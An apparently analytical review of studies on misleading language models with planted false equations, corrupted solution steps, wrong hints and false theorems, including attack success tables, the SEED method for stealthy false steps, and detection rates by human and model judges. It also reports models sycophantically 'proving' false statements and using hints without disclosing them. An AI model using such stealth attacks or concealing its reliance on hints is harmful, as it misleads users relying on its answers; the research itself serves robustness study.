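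Values that a model carries from step to step may be especially vulnerable. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a counter that they wrote down and read back at every step. Inserted blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the processing of each item. Later steps also read back a planted subtotal.

### What happens inside the model

A model might follow 494 because it never computes 504, or because it computes 504 internally but doesn't use it. Researchers investigate this by examining hidden states, the numbers a model calculates between reading its context and choosing a token. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes on hidden states from three-digit additions. The probes could recover the correct sum even when the model's answer was wrong.

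Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, offer a reason why models might not use such a result. They asked four models with at most 3.8 billion parameters to judge solutions to one-digit additions. All four could compute the sums perfectly, but they checked solutions mainly by comparing the numbers in the text. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of its test pairs correctly when the solution contradicted itself, but only 12% when the error was consistent, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The comparison took place in the model's middle layers, before its later layers had finished the sum. When the researchers fed the result from the later layers back into an early layer, the model caught most of the consistent errors.

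An attacker could exploit this by also planting a matching conclusion, such as "14 × 36 = 494, so 407 are left". But the small models had to judge each solution without writing any working. A reasoning model can write out the correct product, 504, which is then in its context and available to every layer when it produces the next token. Written working may therefore close much of the gap, if the model recomputes the product.

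For longer problems, the evidence is harder to interpret. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a solution would be wrong. The probe scored 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5. The researchers tried four ways of using the signal, including asking the model to revise solutions the probe flagged, and none produced a meaningful improvement.

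Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but cannot act on them. To check whether the probe was detecting hard problems instead of errors, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts had clearly higher probe scores in three of four non-reasoning models. In the one reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts to compare, and the difference was not significant. None of the errors was planted, so the study does not show whether a model that adopts 494 has any internal sign of the mistake.

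### Whether more checking makes errors die out

If a model keeps checking its work, a planted error might be expected to disappear. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) supports this with a formula for a model that revises its answer in rounds. Let *c* be the chance that it keeps a right answer and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The chance of being right after round *t* is

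*P*ₜ = *cP*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(1 − *P*ₜ₋₁).

With *c* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.5, an answer that starts wrong has a 50% chance of being right after one round, 73% after two and 83% after three, and the chance approaches 91% with further rounds. An answer that starts right approaches the same limit, so the planted start makes no difference in the long run. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar model, in which a solution moves between "correct" and "incorrect" with fixed probabilities.

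Both papers assume that each round depends only on the latest solution. The clerk's note breaks this assumption if it stays in the context, because the model reads 494 again at every check. If rereading it lowered *c* to 0.8 and *f* to 0.3, the limit would be 60%, however many rounds the model ran. Repeated checks may also share a flaw, such as comparing numbers without recomputing them.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on checkable errors that varies how long a model reasons and compares planted false lines with true lines of similar length. If checking works, the loss of accuracy should approach zero as the model reasons longer. If the loss levels off above zero and disappears only when software deletes the planted line, its continued presence is probably the cause. The researchers would also have to read the model's working, since a model can express doubt about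 494 and still answer 407. If accuracy also fell when the model never used 494, the adoption-and-recovery formula would miss part of the effect.

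## Experiments with false equations in the user's question

The most direct way to test a planted error is to put it next to a question the model can already answer. Feng and colleagues did this with 400 mathematics questions, 100 from each of four public datasets (MathQA, MATH, GSM8K and MetaMath). To get correct equations for each question, they first had GPT-4 write them. They dropped questions that GPT-4 got wrong, since its equations might have been wrong too. They also dropped questions with solutions of fewer than five steps.

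GPT-4o-mini then corrupted the equations using rules drawn from research on people's mathematical mistakes. It changed a number (usually by around 10%, sometimes by adding or dropping a digit), replaced one operation with another, or swapped the two sides of an operation. In the storeroom problem, 14 × 36 might have become 14 × 39 or 14 + 36. In one of the study's examples, the ninth term of an arithmetic sequence, which is *a* + 8*d*, became *a* × 8*d*. The user's message presented the corrupted equations as ones "that can be used to solve the problem", followed by the unaltered question.

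### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives the results for the eight models in the preprint. Each score covers only questions that the model had already answered correctly once.

| Model | Rerun without false equations | With false equations | Apparent loss, with no rerun | Loss relative to the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.73% | 40.74% | 59.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.25% | 38.41% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
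| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.43% | 38.30% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.43% | 56.69% | 43.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.22% | 73.46% | 26.5% | 22.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.92% | 26.38% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.20% | 55.84% | 44.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.03% | 85.64% | 14.4% | 12.6% |

False equations lowered every model's accuracy, and each model's 95% confidence intervals with and without them are far apart. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. Among the Llama models, the 3B and 11B versions lost more than the 1B version, and the 90B version lost about as much as the 1B.

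That last comparison depends on the rerun. The "apparent loss" column shows the attack success rate the researchers would have reported if they had assumed that a model always repeats a correct answer. On that measure, Llama-3.2-1B looks much more vulnerable than the 90B model, at 59% against 43%. Measured against the rerun, the losses are 43% and 41%. Almost all of the 16-point gap came from the small model's inconsistency rather than from the false equations.

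The inconsistency matters because selecting questions by a single correct answer also selects for luck. If *p*ᵢ is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, the expected score on a rerun of the selected questions is roughly

∑*p*ᵢ² / ∑*p*ᵢ.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 50. It will get about 60 right the first time, 45 from the easier group and 15 from the harder one. If it answers those 60 again, it will get about 45 right, or 75%. A researcher who planted errors in those 60 questions, without also rerunning them unchanged, would report an attack success rate of about 25% even if the errors had no effect.

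Feng and colleagues could have made each model's answers repeatable by having it always choose its most probable next token, but they decided against this because it makes the reasoning worse. Instead they took five answers per question with the false equations and five without, and counted how often a correct answer in one set matched a correct answer in the other. For the clean baseline, they paired the five clean answers with shuffled copies of themselves. Unless they excluded cases in which an answer was paired with its own copy, the baseline is somewhat too high, and so are the losses calculated from it.

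### What the models did with the equations

Feng and colleagues measured how often models adopted the errors and how often they recovered by having GPT-4o label the working in 400 responses from the eight models to questions they could answer. By default, the models tried to correct the false equations in 14.50% of responses and got the correction right in 9.75%. In the other 85.50%, they did not warn the user that the equations were wrong, whether or not the final answer was correct.

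The models followed the false equations in 167 of the 400 responses (41.75%). Of those 167, 106 ended in a wrong answer and 61 in the right one. In the adoption-and-recovery formula, the adoption rate *a* was about 0.42 and the recovery rate *r* about 0.37.

The recovery rate probably overstates how well the models recover, because some of the false equations could not have changed the answer. One question asks for the units digit of (5! × 5! + 6! × 5!) ÷ 3. The corrupted equation replaces 6! with 7!, but both versions give a number ending in 0, so a model that followed the error would still score a point. An attacker who tested errors beforehand would discard this one.

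The labels for the models' working are also less certain than the scores for their final answers. Three annotators checked a sample, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 on whether a final answer was correct but ranged from 0.43 to 0.87 on the labels for the working. It is often hard to tell whether a model "followed" an equation that its working only partly resembles.

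### What the design leaves open

The rules altered equations more or less at random, and some results are absurd. For example, one equation in the arithmetic-sequence example sets *d* equal to *a* divided by the fiftieth term and multiplied by 53. An attacker who picked the error that is hardest to notice or that changes the answer most might do more damage than the table shows.

But other features of the experiment made the attack easier. The user vouched for the equations, and the model had a reason to trust them because the system prompt contained a worked example in which the supplied equations were true and led to the right answer. The clerk's note in the storeroom would come with no such example. A question could also contain several false equations, while an attacker might manage to plant only one.

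The accuracy figures count all wrong answers alike, so they are weak evidence about whether the thief could make the storeroom's system give the specific wrong answer 407. No reported condition used irrelevant text of similar length, so distraction may explain part of the loss in accuracy. It probably doesn't explain most of the loss, given how often the models visibly used the false equations.

### The same test on reasoning models

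The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Feng and colleagues later ran the test on four reasoning models and put the results on the study's project page. Two of the four are small models "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, meaning developers trained them on R1's output.

| Reasoning model | Rerun without false equations | With false equations | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
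| R1-distilled Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 89.30% | 74.47% | 16.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-2.5-14B | 97.59% | 91.13% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 90.20% | 33.57% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 98.22% | 84.63% | 13.8% |

Three of the four reasoning models lost less than most of the older models. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about half as much as GPT-4o-mini. Training in long reasoning may be the cause, but the two groups also differ in age, size and developer, so the comparison can't establish it. A cleaner test would compare one model with its thinking switched on and off.

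DeepSeek-R1 lost more than any other model except Mixtral 8×7B. This is surprising because R1 is the strongest member of its family, and both models distilled from it did much better. R1 scored 33.57% with the false equations, almost the same as the 33.45% it scored when the system prompt told it to follow the user's equations. When the prompt told it to correct errors, it scored 77.13%. R1 could evidently find many of the errors, but by default it worked from the equations it received.

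The abstract on the project page gives a lower range of losses for reasoning models, 4.30% to 19.97%. These figures match the runs in which the prompt told the models to correct errors. Ordinary users are unlikely to add that instruction, so the table above is a better guide to the losses they would see.

### Whether a model is wrong to follow the user

R1's behaviour could be defended on the grounds that a user who supplies equations may want an answer based on them, as in a hypothetical question. Feng and colleagues count only the answer to the original question as correct. When a reply contains several numbers, their scoring script takes the one after "The answer is", so a model that solved both versions and explained the difference would still pass or fail on that number.

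The instruction to correct errors answers much of this objection, because it tells the model that the user's input could be wrong and what to do about it. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini still lost 10.02% with the instruction and Llama-3.2-90B lost 28.38%, so deference to the user explains only part of the harm to these two models. R1's loss fell from 62.8% to 14.5%, so deference may well have caused most of its harm. Deference is still a problem for a user who pastes in a worksheet with false equations and wants the right answer.

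The researchers also tried the reverse and told the eight older models to follow whatever equations the user gave. The models did so in only 37.75% of responses, slightly less often than with no instruction. GPT-4o-mini gave the original answer 82.49% of the time. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble reasoning from premises that contradict what they know. But a random corruption rarely creates a hypothetical situation that a model could reason about. If an equation has 7! in place of 6! and the question still says 6!, the equation contradicts the question. A fairer test would change the question and the equations together, as in a problem set in base eight. The researchers describe this part of their work as an initial study.

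### False theorems offered for proof

Requests to prove a false theorem mostly avoid the difficulty, since a proof of a false statement is wrong whatever the user wanted. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built *BrokenMath*, a benchmark of 504 false statements based on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem and its solution and asked for a version that was plausible but demonstrably false. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and removed versions that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false.

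Some of the changes are very small. One problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version asks for a proof that it has no nonreal root. Other false versions ask for a proof that an incorrect numerical answer is right, or for a counterexample that doesn't exist.

Petrov and colleagues tested ten models, each with its largest reasoning budget, and counted how often a model missed the flaw and produced a "proof". They call this sycophancy, meaning uncritical acceptance of what a user says. The rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 29.0% of the statements, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.1, at 70.2%. It was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.6% for o4-mini. Three GPT-5-mini calls judged each response by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels for 95% of a sample of 250.

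Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false ones, with a correlation of −0.62. Difficulty also mattered within individual models. On the proof questions, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to prove the original and 21.5% when it had succeeded. For Qwen3-235B, the rates were 83.5% and 55.6%. The difference was small for GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.

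Feng and colleagues found no significant link between difficulty and harm, but they looked only at questions that each model had answered correctly at least once. The closest equivalent in *BrokenMath* is the set of problems that a model had solved, and even there GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements. Its rate might be lower on problems that it can reliably solve, since some of those successes may have been lucky and Petrov and colleagues did not correct for inconsistency as Feng and colleagues did. A newer model that solves more of the problems would probably accept fewer of the false versions, though GPT-5's results give no reason to expect zero.

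Petrov and colleagues also compared proof questions with numerical-answer questions of similar difficulty. Most models accepted false statements more often when the task was a proof, by as much as 22.5% for Qwen3-235B, but Grok-4 and both DeepSeek models accepted them more often when the answer was numerical. Tests that use only numerical answers, as Feng and colleagues' does, may therefore miss some of the danger in tasks that ask for an argument.

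In one variation, the researchers asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from the benchmark, and then asked it to prove the theorem as if it were its own. The models accepted false statements even more often than before, by up to 15.6%. A dishonest service between the user and the model could rewrite an earlier reply in the same way, unless the provider checks for it.

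A false theorem differs from a false intermediate fact because it is the conclusion the user asks for, so a model that rejects it also has to refuse the task as stated. A model that finds 14 × 36 = 494 in a clerk's note can ignore the line and still do everything the user wanted. Models may therefore accept false theorems more often than false subtotals of similar difficulty.

### Wrong answers offered as hints

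An attacker can also skip the intermediate step and state a wrong final answer. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, neither of which is a reasoning model. The researchers added a hint directly after each problem. In some cases they attributed the answer to the user's professor, and in others they presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete. The hint gave either the answer itself or an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate. To make a wrong numerical answer, the researchers multiplied the correct one by a random number and added or subtracted up to 100, so many of the hints must have been implausible.

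Wrong hints reduced accuracy much more on GSM-Hard, a set of school problems, than on the harder MATH-500. On GSM-Hard, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68.04% to 44.96% and GPT-4o's from 67.68% to 58.18%. On MATH-500, Gemini lost about five percentage points and GPT-4o gained one, which is too small a change to be meaningful with 100 questions in each dataset.

The study's accuracy figures may understate the harm because they leave out replies that broke the required format. On 100 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 68.49% to 62.86% when the professor's answer was wrong. But the number of replies in the right format fell from 73 to 35, and the number of those that were correct fell from 50 to 22. The remaining replies may have contained right answers in the wrong format or been cut off at the 3,000-token limit, but either way a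 user would have received far fewer usable answers.

Whether the user would notice depends partly on whether the reply mentions the hint. GPT-4o rarely mentioned hints that stated the answer outright. On AIME, it mentioned a wrong answer from the professor in 2.22% of replies and a wrong "restricted" answer in 1.11%, compared with 11% to 15% for wrong hints written as expressions. Gemini's rates were about 26% to 28% for plain answers and 69% to 75% for expressions. An expression gives the model something to work out, which tends to appear in the reply. For the same reason, a planted equation should be easier to trace than a bare wrong answer.

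These rates cover all replies in the right format, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so they do not measure how often a misled model failed to mention it. Correct hints provide better evidence of unacknowledged use. In tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME rose from 17.53% to 70.83% when the "restricted" answer was correct, but the model mentioned the hint in only 3.12% of replies. It must therefore have used the answer without saying so in about half of all replies.

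Reasoning models might be expected to disclose more because they write out much more working. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research by Chen and colleagues, who gave models hints on multiple-choice questions and found that the models often changed their answers without acknowledging the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test on reasoning models from several developers. The models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to a judge based on a Sonnet model, and 82.6% of the time according to a second method that combined text matching with another model.

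The two methods disagreed most about sycophancy hints, by 43 percentage points. In every model family that *Lie to Me* covered, models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. An equation that the user vouches for is more like a social-pressure hint.

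## Experiments with flawed working placed in the prompt

When a user pastes in false equations, the model still writes its own solution. An attacker can instead give the model part or all of a solution that already contains a mistake. Peng and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, SEED, on models from 2024. Cheng and colleagues studied the accidental case, in which newer reasoning models read a wrong solution that another model had produced while trying to solve the problem.

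### How SEED builds its false steps

Suppose the usual working for the storeroom problem has five lines: 10 × 36 = 360, 4 × 36 = 144, 360 + 144 = 504, 504 − 87 = 417, and a last line stating the answer. In Peng and colleagues' main experiments, the platform supplies 60% of the steps, here the first three. An assistant model makes these steps wrong before the target model continues.

In the simpler version of SEED, the assistant alters only the last of the supplied steps. The third line might become "360 + 144 = 494", and the target model then continues to 407. The assistant is told to change only certain digits or words, which keeps the false step similar to the true one in length and form. Peng and colleagues expected this version to be the weaker of the two. They argue that models attend most to the beginning and end of their input, and the altered step is at the end. One false step may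 also be too little to mislead a model.

The other version changes the problem. The assistant solves the original, then writes a similar problem with a different answer and solves that too. If the new problem has 34 bolts in a box, the opening steps are 10 × 34 = 340, 4 × 34 = 136 and 340 + 136 = 476. The arithmetic is correct, and the target model should continue to 389. But the user's problem, still in the context, has 36 bolts in a box, so anyone who compares the working with the question can find the error.

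With multiple-choice questions the assistant first picks a wrong option and then writes a problem to fit it. An assistant that has misjudged the original question could pick the right option by accident. If it answers correctly with probability *P* and there are *K* options, Peng and colleagues put the chance of this at

(1 − *P*) × 1/(*K* − 1).

Suppose an assistant answers five-option questions correctly 80% of the time, and the attacker randomly picks one of the four options it didn't choose to use as the false answer. That option will actually be correct only 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.25), so even a mediocre assistant is good enough for choosing false answers.

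In the changed-problem version, the platform also writes the wrong final answer before the false steps, so in the storeroom example the model would read "389" before any working. Peng and colleagues removed this answer in a separate test and found that it had contributed to the attack's success. The changed-problem version therefore shows what an attacker can do with false steps and a false answer together, which makes the altered-step version the cleaner test of a false intermediate fact.

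### How often SEED worked

Peng and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets: MATH, GSM8K (school word problems), MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) and CSQA (multiple-choice common sense). From MATH, they used only algebra problems from the lowest three of its five difficulty levels, so these questions are easier than the dataset's reputation suggests. The table gives results for prompts without worked examples, and its attack columns show success rates.

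| Model | MATH: accuracy without attack | MATH: altered step | MATH: changed problem | GSM8K: accuracy without attack | GSM8K: altered step | GSM8K: changed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 21.5% | 28.6% | 93.0% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 28.6% | 44.7% | 88.1% | 23.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 54.1% | 36.0% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.9% | 50.0% | 72.2% | 52.0% | 67.2% | 80.4% |

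Both versions worked on every model, but changing the problem worked better. Altering a single step still turned about a fifth of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong on problems that were fairly easy for it.

Peng and colleagues don't report a second run without the attack, so answers that varied between runs may have inflated some of these success rates, especially Mistral's. Overall accuracy is a safer guide because it counts all 500 questions both with and without the attack. On MATH, the changed-problem version cut Mistral's accuracy from 33.9% to 13.8%, a relative loss of 59%, compared with the attack's 72.2% success rate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 64.4%, a relative loss of 24%, which is much closer to the attack's 28.6% success rate on that model.

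The experiment also lacks a run with correct opening steps. A model might do slightly worse when continuing someone else's working, even if that working is sound, and here that loss would be counted as a success for the attacker.

The largest gap between the versions was on common-sense questions. The altered step misled GPT-4o on 8.1% of the CSQA questions it had answered correctly, and the changed problem misled it on 60.5%. This may be because common-sense questions have no calculation to redo, and the changed-problem version leads toward a specific wrong option from the start.

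Worked examples in the prompt helped in some cases but not others. The altered step misled GPT-4o on 37.2% of MathQA questions without examples and 6.4% with them. On MATH, though, the changed-problem version succeeded slightly more often with examples (33.0%) than without (28.6%).

Some numbers in the paper's main results table look wrong. Peng and colleagues compare SEED with "Adding Mistake", a method that other researchers designed to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In all eight cells, both Mistral rows for Adding Mistake repeat the results of a different attack, the altered step, on Llama3-8B. Four of GPT-4o's accuracy figures for Adding Mistake are also copies from that Llama3-8B row. If the table were correct, planting mistakes would have raised Mistral's accuracy on MATH from 33.9% to 40.6%. These are almost certainly copying errors, so those cells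 are not reliable evidence of which method is stronger.

At least one cell in SEED's own results has a similar problem. For the changed-problem version of the attack on MathQA, SEED reports 34.6% as both the attack's success rate against Qwen and Qwen's accuracy. Qwen's accuracy started at 87.3%, so if the attack spoiled only 34.6% of its correct answers, its accuracy could not have dropped below about 57%. Several other cells are off by smaller amounts. GPT-4o's figures for MATH and GSM8K are consistent.

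Peng and colleagues observe that GPT-4o and Qwen, which had the highest accuracy without an attack, were also the hardest to mislead. They argue that a model resists better on questions that it can answer. On MATH, they report that the attack modified GPT-4o's answers to 28.6% of the questions the model had got right and 64.1% of those it had got wrong. However, their formula counts an answer as modified whenever it is wrong under attack, even if it was already wrong. Most wrong answers would stay wrong without any attack, so the comparison is very weak evidence about resistance.

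Peng and colleagues found that the changed-problem version of the attack generally did well when it supplied 40% to 60% of the solution steps. With fewer steps, the model did more of its own reasoning and the success rate fell sharply. With more, the success rate also dropped in some cases, most noticeably for GPT-4o and Qwen on MATH. The researchers suggest that a model given a nearly finished solution starts reviewing it instead of continuing it, but they did not check this by counting corrections. A simpler possible explanation is that longer working for a changed problem contradicts the question more often. For example, if three lines of the working refer to boxes of 34, the model has three chances to notice that the boxes hold 36.

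### Wrong answers placed before the reasoning

Xu, Qi and Xu introduced preemptive-answer attacks earlier in 2024. In the milder form, the attacker tells the model to answer first and reason afterwards. In the stronger form, the attacker also supplies a false answer. Hu and colleagues describe the model's subsequent reasoning as anchored to the answer, even an incorrect one.

Peng and colleagues compared these attacks with SEED. They added the same kind of instruction to SEED's changed-problem version to make the comparison fair. The table shows GPT-4o's results without worked examples in the prompt.

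| Dataset | Model must answer first | Attacker supplies a false answer first | SEED with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 24.9% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| MathQA | 47.3% | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| CSQA | 10.9% | 17.7% | 51.2% |

On the three mathematics datasets, SEED's false steps were two to six percentage points more effective than a false answer alone. The first column is more surprising because it involves no falsehood. Making GPT-4o answer before it reasoned turned about a quarter of its correct answers on MATH wrong, more than the altered step did (21.5%). A model like GPT-4o needs its written working to get the answer right, so removing the working can do as much harm as corrupting it. The result may not carry over to reasoning models, which normally write their chain of thought before they reply, even when the reply gives the answer first.

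On mathematics, planted steps are only slightly more effective for an attacker than a preemptive-answer attack, but they have a larger advantage in being harder to detect. A preemptive-answer attack gives the model an instruction, which a filter could catch, and produces a reply that oddly starts with the answer.

False evidence and false answers also seem to act at different points in the reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracked how probable the planted answer was as R1-14B, a small reasoning model, worked through medical questions. In corrupted reasoning, that probability reached 0.5 at a median of 35% of the way through with planted evidence, and 72% with a planted answer. When the model resisted, the probability also fell earlier with planted evidence. The study had no matching traces without a planted cue, so part of the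 late rise may reflect when a model normally settles on an answer. If the difference is real, a monitor that looks only for a sudden change near the end of the reasoning would catch false answers better than false evidence.

### Whether people notice

SEED's main claimed advantage is stealth. Peng and colleagues measured it by asking judges whether a solution came from an attacked prompt. The judges were GPT-4o and the 20 doctoral students. Each student rated ten solutions per condition for each of two datasets. The GPT-4o column below covers GPT-4o's own solutions to MATH problems, without worked examples in the prompt.

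| Solutions | Flagged by GPT-4o (MATH) | Flagged by students (MATH) | Flagged by students (CSQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Not reported | 9% | 8% |
| SEED, altered step | 3.2% | 17% | 15% |
| SEED, changed problem | 5.2% | 20% | 21% |
| Model must answer first | 43.9% | 36% | 38% |
| False answer supplied first | 35.3% | 44% | 42% |
| BadChain | 100% | 97% | 96% |

SEED is clearly harder to spot than the older attacks, but Peng and colleagues are generous in describing the students' rates for SEED as close to the rate for unattacked solutions. Twenty students rated ten solutions each, which makes 200 judgements per cell. On MATH, that means about 18 flags for unattacked solutions, 34 for SEED's altered step and 40 for its changed problem. The students flagged SEED's solutions about twice as often as ordinary ones, even though they had only ten seconds and were told not to calculate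 anything.

These rates also mix successful attacks with failed ones. When Peng and colleagues counted only successful attacks, GPT-4o flagged 14.8% of its own MATH solutions under the changed-problem version. For Qwen's solutions, the rate was 21.6% on MATH and 34.4% on GSM8K. They give no such breakdown for the students, but the difference could be large. If three attacks in ten succeeded and the students flagged failed attacks at the ordinary 9%, an overall rate of 20% would mean they flagged about 46% of the successful ones.

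The attack was easier to detect on weaker models. On Mistral's MATH solutions, GPT-4o flagged 21.9% for the altered step and 38.2% for the changed problem. Mistral was also the easiest model to mislead, so an attacker who targets the model where the attack succeeds most often is also more likely to be detected.

The students had been told to look for attacks, whereas a real user normally has no reason to suspect one. But the form reproduced in the paper appears to show only the solutions, without the problems. A reader who sees "10 × 34 = 340" without the question cannot know that the boxes hold 36 bolts, but the storekeeper who asked it would know at once. So the experiment supports the claim that a hurried reader misses most of SEED's solutions, but it doesn't show that the user who asked the question would miss them.

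### Wrong drafts shown to reasoning models

The four models SEED targeted were released in 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models from 2025, but without an attacker. They put one or two wrong solutions, produced by strong open-weight models, in the prompt as drafts. The models were instructed to check each draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give a correct solution. Cheng and colleagues call the loss of accuracy these drafts caused "contextual drag".

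To make the drafts plausible, Cheng and colleagues used wrong answers from the three open-weight models that did best on each of the eight tasks, with the chains of thought removed. Each open-weight model answered every question 16 times, and the researchers kept only questions to which these three models gave at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 to 21 problems in each of the four mathematics competition sets, but several hundred in some of the other tasks.

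The table shows results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, a high-school math competition. The last column is for a version of the prompt that no longer told the model to check the draft.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft, with orders to check it | One wrong draft, no orders to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.23% | 90.38% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.50% | 81.73% | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.37% | 61.54% | 62.50% |
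| Nemotron-7B | 67.79% | 52.40% | 46.63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.83% | 55.29% | 58.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.81% | 31.25% | 34.13% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.92% | 18.75% | 46.63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.67% | 20.19% | 19.23% |

Every model in the table did worse with a wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy. GPT-5 lost about six percentage points.

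Most of GPT-OSS-20B's collapse on the competition sets depended on combining a wrong draft with an order to check it. When Cheng and colleagues dropped the order, the model scored 46.63%, only about five points below its score with no draft. Its score on AIME 2024 was also higher without the order, at 41.25% compared with 17.50%. The paper does not explain why the order matters so much. An attacker who slipped a wrong draft into an ordinary conversation, which would contain no such order, should expect a much smaller effect on this model.

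For the other open-weight models in the table, removing the instruction to check the draft made little difference, and in some cases it lowered scores. Nemotron-32B scored 49.43% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the instruction and 39.44% without it. Contextual drag is therefore not just a side effect of the instruction, although the instruction largely explains the most striking number in the study.

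The evidence of harm is thin for the strongest models. GPT-5's loss on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one problem out of 13. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its score barely changed on AIME 2024 (88.75% to 88.13%) and rose slightly on HMMT 2024, a harder student competition, but fell from 91.07% to 84.82% on HMMT 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on AIME 2024 with or without a wrong draft. The 95% confidence intervals that Cheng and colleagues give for the open-weight models are mostly within about two points either way, but they can only reflect repeated attempts at the same few problems. A different set of 13 problems could easily have shifted any score by more than two points.

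The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro call for some caution because the two models' scores are identical in each of the three AIME 2025 conditions (no draft, one draft and two drafts) and without a draft on both HMMT sets. With so few problems this could be coincidence, but it could also be a copying error.

The larger tasks give more reliable results, but only for open-weight models, because Cheng and colleagues could not afford to run the proprietary ones on them. On 569 questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, one wrong draft cut Nemotron-32B's accuracy from 67.25% to 32.74%, and two cut it to 20.09%. Across the study, small models usually lost more accuracy than large ones, but large models were also affected.

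The experiment had no condition with an irrelevant or neutral draft, so it can't fully separate the harm of a false solution from that of a longer prompt. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy a great deal, which suggests that extra length does little damage, but this evidence is limited because a correct draft also gives away the answer.

All these losses are on problems that strong open-weight models already found tricky. A model that can easily multiply 14 by 36 is much more likely to reject a false product of 494 than to find a subtle flaw in an olympiad solution.

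### How a draft shapes the next attempt

A model could do worse after a wrong draft because it copies the answer, copies the approach, or gets distracted. Cheng and colleagues looked for copied structure using the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

If the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a wrong draft might propose (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which equals 25. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as the branching points that join them. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of single-point changes (insertions, deletions or relabelings) needed to turn one tree into the other. Replacing the plus sign in the draft with a multiplication sign gives (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) =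 24, a correct solution at a distance of one. The expression 3 × (4 + 6 − 2) also equals 24, but its tree has a different shape and takes several changes to reach.

Cheng and colleagues found that models' solutions were significantly closer in structure to a wrong draft when the models had read it than when they had not. The prompt allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, which alone could have produced the resemblance, so the researchers removed that permission and ran the test again. The pattern stayed much the same. It also appeared when models read two wrong drafts and the researchers measured each solution's distance to the nearer one.

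A solution can resemble a wrong draft and still be correct, as the solution at a distance of one shows, so a model might do well to repair a nearly correct draft. But accuracy on the 653 puzzles also fell, from 78.48% to 43.40% for Qwen3-32B with one draft and to 25.47% with two. Together, the two findings fit the idea that a wrong draft keeps models searching near a failed attempt. They don't prove it, because the distances are averages over all solutions and the paper does not trace how many failures came from staying too close to the draft.

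Solutions to the Game of 24 are easy to compare because each one is a small tree, whereas long proofs and medical arguments have no agreed structure.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If models answered wrongly only because they missed the error in the draft, telling them about it should prevent the wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state several times, in capitals, that the draft was incorrect and that the model must not copy its answer. These are the results on the Game of 24.

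| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Same draft, labelled incorrect | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 89% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% | 80% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% | 76% |
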